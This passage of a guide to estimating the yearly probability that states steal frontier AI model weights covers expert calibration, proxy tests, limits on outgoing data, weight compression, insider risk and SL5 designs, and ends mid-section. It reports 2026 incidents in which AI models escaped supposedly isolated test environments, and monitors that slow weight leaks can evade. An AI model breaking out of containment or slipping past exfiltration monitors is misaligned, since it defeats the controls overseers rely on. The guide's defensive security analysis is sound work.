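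An estimator can combine both considerations in one figure. If a quarter of thieves would use the model openly, and 90 percent of those thefts would become known compared with 10 percent of the rest, the overall share that becomes known is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they are easier to argue about than d as a whole. Officials may be able to use a higher share than outsiders can, because their intelligence services might learn of a theft by spying on the thief and keep it secret.

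### Late discovery and a more valuable target

Thefts also take time to become known, so the most recent years without a known theft are the weakest evidence. Suppose a theft from three years ago has a 50 percent chance of having become known by now, one from two years ago 30 percent, and one from last year 10 percent. The five developers' 15 developer-years then provide about as much evidence as 4.5 developer-years in which every theft would be known, and last year accounts for only 0.5 of those. Yet last year's models are the developers' best so far, so they are the ones a state would most want.

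The early years are weak evidence for a different reason, because the models were worth less then. In 2023, GPT-4 made no discoveries like the encryption weaknesses of December 2026, which the NSA called a "significant threat", though not an immediate one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A lack of known thefts in 2023 may only show that few states were trying yet.

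If the expected number of thefts per developer doubled each year because states tried harder, a developer-year from last year would count as half of one today, and one from two years ago as a quarter. The 15 developer-years would then be equivalent to 5 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 1), or 8.75, at today's level of risk. Even if every theft became known, the upper limit for the current year would be 29 percent instead of 18.1 percent. Better defences since 2023 would offset some of this increase, but we can't tell how much from the clean record alone.

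The invented example built from attempts and success rates gave 16.5 percent a year. If every theft became known, a developer facing that risk would have only a 6.7 percent chance of a clean record over 15 years, so a clean record would count against the estimate without quite ruling it out. If only 30 percent of thefts became known, the chance would be 47 percent, and the record would hardly count against the estimate. The same example with weaker defences gave 48 percent a year. The chance of a clean record would then be 1 in 18,000 if every theft became known, but about 10 percent if 30 percent did. The known record is therefore some reason to doubt very high estimates, but it is little help in choosing between moderate ones. If 30 percent of thefts become known, a clean record is only about 1.6 times as likely with an annual probability of 5 percent as with one of 15 percent.

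## Elicit and calibrate expert judgement

The lack of known thefts is little help in choosing between an annual probability of 5 percent and one of 15 percent, so much of the estimate has to come from expert judgement. This judgement is unusually hard to check because, unlike a weather forecaster who sees results daily, someone who estimates the chance of weight theft may never learn the outcome. If the true probability for one developer were 3 percent a year, the average wait would be 33 years for one theft and 167 years for five. With five developers at the same risk, five thefts would take about 33 years on average, but if only 30 percent of thefts became known, it would take 111 years to learn of five.

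Officials therefore can't judge an estimator by past estimates of weight theft. They need other questions that resemble it and have answers within months.

### How RAND questioned its experts

RAND based its feasibility scores for 38 ways of getting at weights on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts with experience at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

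Nevo and colleagues first asked these experts for scores. In later rounds they shared the tentative results and asked for corrections, and finally they held workshops where the experts could argue face to face. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, though Nevo and colleagues encouraged them to prioritize scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of a number. The published scores are therefore a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average.

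This worked well enough for listing threats, but it has weaknesses for estimating probabilities. An expert who sees a tentative score of 3 may stay close to it, and an expert who says nothing looks the same as one who agrees. Nevo and colleagues also disregarded claims that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use some method when several cases were known. That is reasonable, but it mostly removes low scores, because known cases can prove that a method works and it is very hard to prove the opposite.

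The repeated rounds resemble the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the early 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction as its core principles. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the most senior person on the panel, but the workshops did not provide it.

The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, and the latter two classes are the ones that matter for state theft. They disagreed especially about large stocks of zero-days and about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic signals. They mostly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. They also agreed that nobody knew much about the feasibility of AI-specific methods, such as finding flaws in machine-learning software.

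RAND published one score for each method and class of attacker, so a 3 might mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. An official should treat those two cases very differently. RAND also didn't break the scores down by type of expert, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the government specialists all chose 5, which might reflect classified knowledge that the others lacked.

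### Cooke's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a modified Delphi process called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss the results as a group, and then each make a second private estimate that goes into the final figure. For each question, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies inside their range. Thinking about both extremes first makes people less likely to settle on a number and then draw a narrow range around it.

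But one person's "90 percent sure" may be another's "60 percent sure". When Murray and colleagues put nine security experts through two such rounds, the experts varied greatly in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the late 1980s, now called the classical model, that measures these differences by testing the experts. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. For weight theft, it would work like this:

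1. Turn the thing you want to know into a question with a definite answer, even if nobody could run the experiment. For example: "Of 1,000 OC4 operations against a company with these defences, how many would end with a usable copy of the weights?"
2. Write about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst has or soon will have. One might be how many of a testing firm's last 40 simulated attacks reached their objective.
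3. For every question, ask each expert for a low value with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below it, a middle value with a 50 percent chance, and a high value with a 95 percent chance.
4. Score each expert on the seed questions, and use the scores to decide how much weight each expert's answer to the main question gets.

The score has two parts. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the expert's ranges. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90 percent ranges should miss about one true answer. They would miss three or more about 7 percent of the time, four or more 1.3 percent of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 panels. The full calculation also considers whether the true answers tend to lie above or below the expert's middle values. The second part, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could avoid being wrong by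 giving a uselessly wide range, such as "between 0 and 1,000", every time. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two parts, and anyone below a chosen level of statistical accuracy gets no weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects results from 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5 percent level. They were scientists and engineers answering questions about their own fields, and there is no obvious reason security experts would do better.

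Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels had a better combined score than panels with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They were slightly less accurate, but their narrower ranges made up for it. The good experts' performance also reflected more than luck. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, the real panel's average accuracy beat 95 percent of the shuffled ones in 20 studies, while chance alone would have produced two or three.

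How an analyst combines experts' answers matters nearly as much as how much each expert's answer counts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave an answer close to 200, even when all experts counted equally. A few high guesses could easily pull up the average for weight theft too, since most experts might give a small probability and a few a very large one.

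Averaging the ends of the ranges is also a mistake. If one expert puts the annual probability at 1 to 3 percent and another at 20 to 40 percent, averaging the ends gives 10.5 to 21.5 percent. Nearly all of that range lies between their ranges, where neither expert thinks the answer is. A combined distribution would keep both possibilities, and an official could see that the panel was split.

This record calls for caution, partly because Cooke invented the method and helped write the main studies that validate it. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes earlier tests by other researchers with mixed results, including one in which the weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Colson and Cooke argue that those tests were biased against weighting because they held back one seed question at a time.

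The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were included. A developer with a small panel and ten seed questions would therefore be unwise to rely on one heavily weighted expert. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights gives much of the benefit of Cooke's weights. Averaging only their medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as with equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as with Cooke's weights.

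A language model could take the same test, but the seed answers would have to be missing from its training data, or the test would only measure its memory. *Scalable Delphi* explores panels of language models, which are much cheaper than human experts. The simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used were less uncertain than the human ones, which is worrying because most human experts are already overconfident.

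### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Cooke's method suits questions about quantities. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Metaculus forecast of 1 percent for a public leak of Meta's OPT-175B scored 0.01², or 0.0001, because no leak happened. A forecast of 10 percent would have scored 0.01. If the weights had leaked, the scores would have been 0.98 and 0.81.

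A single question reveals little, because whoever names the lowest number wins whenever a rare event fails to happen. In an invented example with 20 simulated attacks on a developer, of which four succeed, the averages would be:

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every attack | 0.250 |
| 5% for every attack | 0.183 |
| 20% for every attack | 0.160 |
| 60% for five attacks (three succeed) and 7% for the other 15 (one succeeds) | 0.107 |

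The forecaster who always says 20 percent is perfectly calibrated and the one in the last row is well calibrated, but only the second can tell a dangerous attack from a hopeless one. A developer needs that distinction when deciding what to fix.

The Brier score separates small probabilities poorly. If the true chance of an event is 3 percent, a forecaster who says 3 percent will average 0.0291 and one who says 0.1 percent will average 0.0299. The second forecaster has understated the risk thirtyfold but scores only 3 percent worse. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes that error much more. The two forecasters would average 0.135 and 0.208, and anyone who had called the event impossible would get an infinitely bad score if it happened. An official who worries that estimators are treating theft as practically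 impossible should use the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score.

### Proxy events

Security experts overestimated attackers' success in one test of their judgement. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, surveyed 15 participants before a cyber defence exercise in which a 16-person team attacked six defending teams. The experts estimated how often an attacker could run their own code on a target machine by exploiting a serious software flaw. A model fitted to their answers predicted an 80 percent success rate, and the lowest individual estimate was 50 percent. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33 percent.

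Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "attack". Holm and colleagues counted each run of an exploit, but some experts may have pictured an attacker trying repeatedly. By that definition the success rate was 100 percent, because the attackers broke into every type of system in the comparison at least once. The exercise also matched only one of the survey's eight scenarios, and not perfectly. Still, the experts varied in accuracy, and their credentials predicted it poorly. The most accurate had 13 years of experience and rated their own expertise 3 out of 5, and many of the others had stronger credentials. Holm and colleagues recommended weighting experts by a proper score such as Cooke's. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* had used his method for 24 scenarios of this type, so it can be applied to hacking.

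The attacker's skill matters just as much. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) used ready-made tools in 1,223 attempts to break into machines. Eight attempts succeeded, all with the same tool. This 0.7 percent success rate is a fair guide to what a novice can do, but it is almost useless for estimating a state's chances.

A developer that wants to score its estimators therefore has to fix the attacker, the starting point and the objective in advance. A good test question might be: "Will the testers, starting with no access, copy a one-terabyte dummy file from the weights servers to an outside machine within 90 days?" The estimator writes down a probability before the exercise starts. Several kinds of event happen often enough to be useful, though the numbers below are only rough guesses:

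| Proxy event | Results a year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack with a stated objective | A few | Secret state methods, real bribes and threats, and operations that last for years |
| Time taken to detect a planted intrusion | Dozens | Intruders who hide better than the testers, and staff who guess that it is a test |
| Phishing test on employees | Thousands of messages | Everything an attacker has to do after the first click |
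| Disclosed state intrusion at a similar company | A few across the industry | Intrusions that nobody found or announced, and the difficulty of moving terabytes |

Simulated attacks come closest to measuring the success probability in the formula, and Nevo and colleagues list realistic testing by outsiders among their urgent recommendations. A successful simulated attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If ten testers reach the weights in three months, a state operation with 100 people and a year could very probably do so too, but the state might still succeed even if the testers fail.

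Planted intrusions help calibrate estimates for the last stage of a theft, where the outcome depends on whether the defender notices the transfer in time. Phishing tests produce plenty of data, but someone who predicts click rates accurately may know nothing about hardware security or foreign spies. Disclosed intrusions are the only proxy in the table that involves real states. They test estimates of how often states attack better than estimates of how often they succeed, because failed operations rarely reach the news.

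Good scores on all four would show that an estimator is careful with probabilities and knows the field, but not that the estimator is right about OC5 operations, for which there may be no good proxy.

### Public forecasts of weight theft

A few forecasting sites have asked about weight theft directly. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* stood at 41 percent on 9 May 2026. Manifold's users trade mostly in play money, and the market price serves as the probability. The question resolves yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes someone stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models.

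*Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a*, also a Manifold market and not one of Mantic's, stood at 50 percent on 16 December 2025. It requires both the theft and the attribution to happen before 2030, and the developer to have revenue above $500 million. An accusation by an American, British or EU government agency would be enough, but a report from a security company would need confirmation from a major news outlet.

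| Question | Forecast | Participants | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four labs announces a theft of weights before 2027 (Manifold) | 41% | 36 | 9 May 2026 |
| Public attribution of a theft to a Russian actor before 2030 (Manifold) | 50% | 3 | 16 December 2025 |
| Confirmation before 2027 that the Hugging Face "swarm" took OpenAI weights (Metaculus) | 7% | 14 | 9 September 2026 |

The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* covers any theft or leak before 2030, but it had only six forecasters in December 2024.

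None of these figures deserves much trust. A 50 percent chance spread evenly over four years would mean about a 16 percent chance each year of a publicly attributed Russian theft, but that market had only three traders, so its price may have barely moved from where it started. On the larger Manifold market, an automated account that estimated 18 percent moved the price from 43 to 40 percent by betting 78 units of play money. Another commenter estimated about 25 percent and said three things would have to happen: someone steals from one of the named labs, they take weights and not code or data, and the lab announces it. The commenter added that companies have every reason to keep quiet. The market also covers any attacker and any theft since it opened, so its price doesn't convert into a yearly figure for states.

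A forecast of publicly attributed state theft leaves out thefts that are never discovered or never attributed to a state, so it can be far below the chance that a state steals the weights. Suppose a good panel put the chance of a publicly attributed state theft at 3 percent a year. If 30 percent of state thefts became known, and half of those led to a public accusation against a state in time to count toward the forecast, the chance of a state theft would be 3 / (0.3 × 0.5), or 20 percent, almost seven times the panel's figure.

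### Combining what governments and developers know

Forecasters on public sites lack the two best sources of information, which are an intelligence agency's knowledge of the attackers and a developer's knowledge of its own defences. Nevo and colleagues accept that companies can't responsibly share much of what they know with outsiders. But they warn against leaving the assessment to one company's security team, whose idiosyncratic views could affect people far beyond the company.

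The simplest arrangement would split the formula's inputs between an agency and the developer, so that neither has to reveal much. The agency gives the developer an expected number of operations for each class of attacker, without naming countries or sources, and the developer supplies the chance that each operation succeeds.

If the agency supplies only the number of operations, the developer's estimate can be wrong when the agency knows something that changes the success probability. Suppose the developer expects three OC4 operations a year and gives each a 4 percent chance of success, so the annual probability of theft is 11 percent. The agency thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a foreign service has a way into one of the developer's suppliers, which would raise the chance per operation to 50 percent. Including this information raises the annual probability to 28 percent, but the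 developer, without it, would still estimate 11 percent.

A joint panel would avoid this problem. A few of the developer's security staff would get clearances and work through the questions with government analysts, with each side answering privately before and after the discussion. The panel would release only the final distribution. Alternatively, a government team that knows how foreign services work could attack the developer's systems under agreed rules, so the test would draw on some of the classified knowledge without anyone having to explain it. Outsiders couldn't check the reasoning in either case, so it would help to publish the panel's scores on its seed questions.

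A more serious objection is that insiders have reason to estimate low. A high figure could alarm customers, invite regulation and force the company to slow down. Hashim, in *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that the "extreme" measures needed to stop states "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". A company that believes this has a strong incentive to avoid concluding that it needs those measures. But Karnofsky said this openly, and Anthropic has admitted that its defences don't cover the most capable states, so insiders don't always play down the risk.

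Other people on the panel may instead overestimate the probability. A security team that wants a bigger budget gains from a high estimate, and so does an intelligence agency that fears blame for a theft it failed to predict. The experts in the cyber defence exercise overestimated the attackers with no obvious motive for doing so.

Seed questions can expose unintentional bias. If an insider's median estimates were unbiased, the chance that nine or more of ten true answers would be worse than those estimates is about 1 in 93. Seed questions are less useful against deliberate bias, because an insider who knows they will be checked can answer them carefully and then skew the one answer that nobody can check. The best protection is to make the insider's estimate depend on things that outsiders can test. A developer that claims a 4 percent success rate for OC4 operations should also have to predict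 the result of the next simulated attack and let someone else choose the attackers.

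## Revise the estimate when attackers or defences change

The yearly probability of theft depends on how many attempts a developer should expect and how likely each one is to succeed, so an estimator who learns of a change has to decide which of these it affects. If a foreign service assigns more people to target AI companies, the expected number of attempts rises. Better controls at the developer lower each attempt's chance of success, and may also reduce the number of attempts if attackers learn of the controls and turn to a weaker company.

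Detecting a theft in time to stop the transfer lowers the probability that the attempt succeeds. Detecting it only after the transfer is complete does not change the annual probability of theft, but the chance of such detection affects how strongly a year with no known theft suggests that none occurred.

Changes in attacks and defences can cancel out. The earlier invented example, with three OC4 operations a year at 4 percent and 0.2 OC5 operations at 30 percent, gave an annual probability of 16.5 percent. If the number of OC4 operations doubles while better defences halve each one's chance of success, the annual probability is still 16.5 percent. Without the better defences it would have risen to 26 percent, so they reduced the risk even though the estimate didn't change.

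When attackers or defences change partway through the year, the estimator adds up the expected number of successful thefts for each part of the year. For example, six months at a yearly rate of 0.18 and six months at 0.09 give 0.135 expected thefts, or a 12.6 percent probability of at least one theft that year.

### What AI changes for attackers

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which described the distillation campaigns, also covers hacking operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers.

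In one case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rewrite it until it passed. The human operators mostly refined the workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and drone companies. Public reports link it to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers Microsoft blamed for taking its executives' emails in 2023.

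Criminals worked just as fast. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another breach, the attackers started with a single stolen developer credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Criminals also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, so non-state attackers can move that much data out of a company if nothing limits the transfer.

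This is good evidence that the attempt rate could rise. The OC4 operation that RAND describes uses 100 people for a year. If AI let 20 people do the same work, an intelligence service could run up to five times as many operations with its present staff. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a service also needs political approval, and AI does little to speed up recruiting an insider. More countries might also become able to run such an operation. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen adversaries with fewer resources, and some of those will be governments or groups that governments hire.

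The report is much weaker evidence about the success probability against a well-defended developer. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, could see only attackers who used its own models, and didn't report how many attempts failed. The victims included hotel Wi-Fi suppliers and software companies, and nothing suggests that they used isolated networks or hardware limits on outgoing data. But the hackers used Anthropic's weaker models, and a state with something like Mythos 5 might do better.

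It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, judges that the current situation favours attackers and may for some time. That seems right for a hotel or a ministry with old software. A frontier developer is better placed than most defenders because it can use its best model to look for flaws in its own systems before outsiders can use that model.

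Each increase in an input needs its own justification, so that the same evidence is not counted twice. For example, raising both the number of OC4 operations and their success rate by half because "AI makes hackers better" moves the estimate in the invented example from 16.5 to 28 percent.

AI may also make thefts harder to attribute. Anthropic found that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. That makes public accusations against states less likely, so forecasts of publicly attributed theft could fall while the actual risk of theft rises.

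### Why states may try more often

The attempt rate also depends on how much a state wants the model. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research they do inside the company, and less from sales to customers. A state that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and that by April its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

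The attempt rate can also fall. A state whose own models are three months behind gains little from a theft that takes four months to carry out. A state also has less reason to attempt a theft if it has recently succeeded, or if somebody releases the weights of a model that is nearly as good.

Governments can try to lower the attempt rate directly by threatening to retaliate. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance. The effect of such a strategy would be hard to measure, because a developer can't count the operations a state decided not to launch.

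### Limits on outgoing data

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) note in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that Greenblatt proposed in 2024 to cap the data that leaves a model's servers, and that such caps are now part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. A cap makes theft take longer, though it doesn't keep an intruder out.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, builds this delay into the security levels. Its level 4 for weights means a 95 percent chance of stopping an OC4 operation that tries to steal them in under two months. That is much closer to a probability than RAND's "can likely thwart most". A developer that exactly met level 4 and faced three such operations a year would have a 13.9 percent annual probability of theft. But the definition covers only fast thefts, so a developer could meet level 4 and still lose its weights to a thief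 who took ten weeks.

Dean expected frontier models to reach about 10 terabytes by April 2027. To copy a file that size in 90 days, a thief would need roughly 10 megabits a second (80 trillion bits over about 7.8 million seconds), which is less than many home internet connections provide. Under RAND's SL4 cap of three months per terabyte, the same theft would take two and a half years.

If the daily chance of discovery is 3 percent (an invented figure), the earlier formula for the copying stage gives a thief a 91 percent chance of staying unseen for three days and a 6.4 percent chance for 90 days. The cap therefore helps mainly by giving a mediocre alarm many chances to go off.

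However, the file may be smaller than the developer assumes. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a thief can compress weights much further than a company would for everyday use, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. The paper reports 16-fold compression of a small model with little loss of quality. A somewhat larger model lost more quality, though it received less repair training, and the paper's claims of up to 100-fold compression are less certain. The 16-fold figure starts from 16 bits per weight, whereas Dean assumes eight bits for his 10-terabyte file, so the same method would shrink it only about eightfold.

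| Theft of a 10-terabyte model at 10 megabits a second | Days in which discovery would help | Chance of staying unseen on those days |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 90 | 6.4% |
| File compressed eightfold | 11 | 71% |
| Compressed file, and the developer takes four days to act on an alarm | 7 | 81% |

The last row shows the effect of late discovery. If the developer needs four days to confirm an alarm and cut the connection, an alarm in the final four days comes too late to prevent the theft. A slow response makes a short theft much harder to stop but has little effect on a 90-day one.

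The daily chance of discovery may also change with the speed of the transfer. A compressed file can leave at the same slow rate as the full one, so using 3 percent a day for both is reasonable. A thief who finds a faster connection and sends the full file in three days would be much more conspicuous, so 91 percent is probably too high an estimate of the chance of going undetected.

A cap on outbound network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it doesn't protect another copy on a partner's machines. It also can't be set to zero on servers that answer customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Their defence uses a separate, trusted server to repeat the model's work and check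 whether the answers match. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

The 3 percent daily chance does not apply to those 200 days, because the estimate is for an attacker who leaks the weights too slowly for the checks to catch. The main protection is then that the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it, which helps more against economic competition than against misuse.

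Later work tries to catch slow leaks by adding up weak signs over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this on four models while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm to about 1 percent. Keeping false alarms rare matters because staff soon learn to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong. The method typically caught a less informed attacker within 6 to 14 answers, but it missed some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker within the 250 answers tested. It also doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which could help a thief find a faster way to the weights.

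### Fewer people, fewer copies and better chips

Giving fewer people access to the weights makes theft through an insider less likely to succeed, but small cuts achieve little. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with the weights in late 2024. He also assumed that about 0.5 percent of employees with access to sensitive information were compromised, roughly the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person with access to the weights independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised person would be 99 percent among 1,000 people, 63 percent among 200 and 22 percent among 50.

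Ten participants in a workshop poll that Dean reports took a similar view, giving on average a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include a spy or someone under coercion, even if the project tried to avoid it. Such a person wouldn't necessarily get the weights out, especially if every request needed a second person's approval. But it is safer to assume that a large group contains somebody willing to help a foreign service and to estimate how far that person could get.

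Insider-threat programmes are meant to lower the rate itself. The draft SL5 standard sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with the most access to the weights. It also requires two people to be present for work in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation without government help.

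Removing a copy of the weights closes one route to theft, but how much that lowers the risk depends on whether an attacker can switch to another. The risk added by a new copy is easier to overlook. A developer that starts storing weights in a newly rented data centre in June should raise the estimate for the rest of the year unless the site is at least as secure as the others.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, would help most against people who run the machines. Anthropic describes a design that could use it to protect both customers' data and the weights, so that a technician at a cloud provider could control the computer without being able to read the model. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

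Current chips are not secure enough for SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. A technician recruited by a state could carry one out, so an estimator shouldn't set the probability of theft through the cloud to zero just because a provider uses confidential computing. Better chips take years to design, so chip security is unlikely to improve much within the year an estimate covers.

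### The designs for SL5 and their cost

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines these measures on an isolated network. All work that uses the weights directly, including training and running the model, happens in an enclave inside one building. Only code that has passed testing and has a valid signature can run there. Researchers work outside the enclave and get back only what they need, so the outgoing connection can stay slow. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the data cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, so a trend towards smaller models would weaken the design.

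The network has no parts that the public can reach, so a model that serves outside customers can't run on it. But a company may sell a version of its most dangerous model. Keeping Anthropic's Mythos 5 in an enclave, for example, would do little good if a thief could take the identical weights of Fable 5 from an ordinary server. An estimator should therefore base the estimate on the least protected copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a developer could run models at all at SL5.

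RAND estimated in 2024 that measures of this kind could take about five years, or until about 2029. The task force behind the draft has a similar target, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company reaches SL5 by the end of 2027 with extensive help from the government and from AI. The workshop participants he polled gave only a 41.5 percent chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028. In a larger poll, 15 of 27 people disagreed that six months would be enough, even if AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion.

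Disruption to research may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Thiergart said in the talk that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that security clearances take too long. Keeping each enclave in one building could also rule out training a single model across several distant sites, unless engineers can carry the necessary data between sites on disks.

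Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the effort that even smaller steps require. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, transferred some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. These changes should lower the success probability, though Anthropic hasn't published how much they helped in simulated attacks.

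Controls that are expensive or slow down work also put pressure on a company to make exceptions. If researchers keep getting temporary permission to bypass a control because a training run is late, the probability that an attempted theft succeeds gradually rises again, even though the written policy hasn't changed. An estimator should ask for the list of exceptions as well as the list of controls.

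### What the 2026 escapes mean for isolation

Several incidents in 2026 showed that systems thought to be isolated may not be. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident in August, but that case isn't evidence about isolation because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

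Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It searched records of its recent internal tests and found no escapes from its own isolation software, but found other configuration mistakes that models had used.

These were test environments, and a developer would presumably guard an enclave for weights more carefully. Anthropic also says its internal security didn't contribute to the July incidents. Still, skilled companies wrongly believed that systems were isolated, once because of a simple mistake and once because of an unknown flaw. The estimator should allow for both kinds of failure. Suppose an OC4 operation has a 1 percent chance of success against a network that really is isolated and a 15 percent chance against one that only appears to be. If there is a 10 percent chance that the isolation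 has failed, the overall success probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15, or 2.4 percent. More than half of that comes from the case the developer thinks it has ruled out. Regular tests by outsiders would lower the 10 percent, and would probably cost less than another layer of isolation.

### When to make a new estimate

The passing of time can be a reason to revise. In a November 2024 workshop poll reported by Dean, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. That 78 percent is the share of participants who thought a theft likely, not the probability they gave it. If "most likely" means at least 50 percent, their view implies a yearly chance of at least 13 percent across all American companies. Someone who started at exactly 50 percent and knew that no theft had happened in the first two years should now give about 34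 percent for the remaining three. Nobody can rule out a hidden theft, so the forecast should fall by less than that.

A developer could set a regular date for revising its estimate, perhaps every six months, and also revise it after any of these events:

| Event | Input to reconsider first |
|---|---|
| The developer finishes a model that is much better at hacking or AI research | Attempt rate |
| An intelligence agency warns that a foreign service is targeting AI companies | Attempt rate |
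| A rival state loses access to chips, or to another way of copying the model's abilities | Attempt rate |
| A state catches up, or someone releases the weights of a comparable model | Attempt rate, probably downwards |
| Testers reach the weights in a simulated attack, or fail where they succeeded before | Success probability |
| The developer puts a copy in a new data centre or gives many more people access | Success probability |
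| The developer adds, relaxes or makes exceptions to an important control | Success probability |
| The weights become much smaller, or researchers find a better way to compress them | Success probability, through the time a theft takes |
| Someone finds a serious flaw in a chip, a supplier's product or a network thought to be isolated | Success probability, for every developer that shares the weakness |
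| Monitoring improves, or an investigation finds an old intrusion that it missed | Success probability, and the chance that past thefts would have become known |
| Credible evidence emerges that a state has stolen any developer's weights | All of them |

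## State the estimate in numbers and words

An estimator has to explain the annual probability to people who had no part in the work, such as a company's board, an auditor or a minister. They will act on what they think it means, so the statement should leave them little to guess. A complete statement gives the event, the period, and the attackers and defences it assumes. It also gives a central figure, a range, the main reasons for both, the estimator's confidence in the evidence, and the date of the next review.

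### A complete statement

An invented developer might write:

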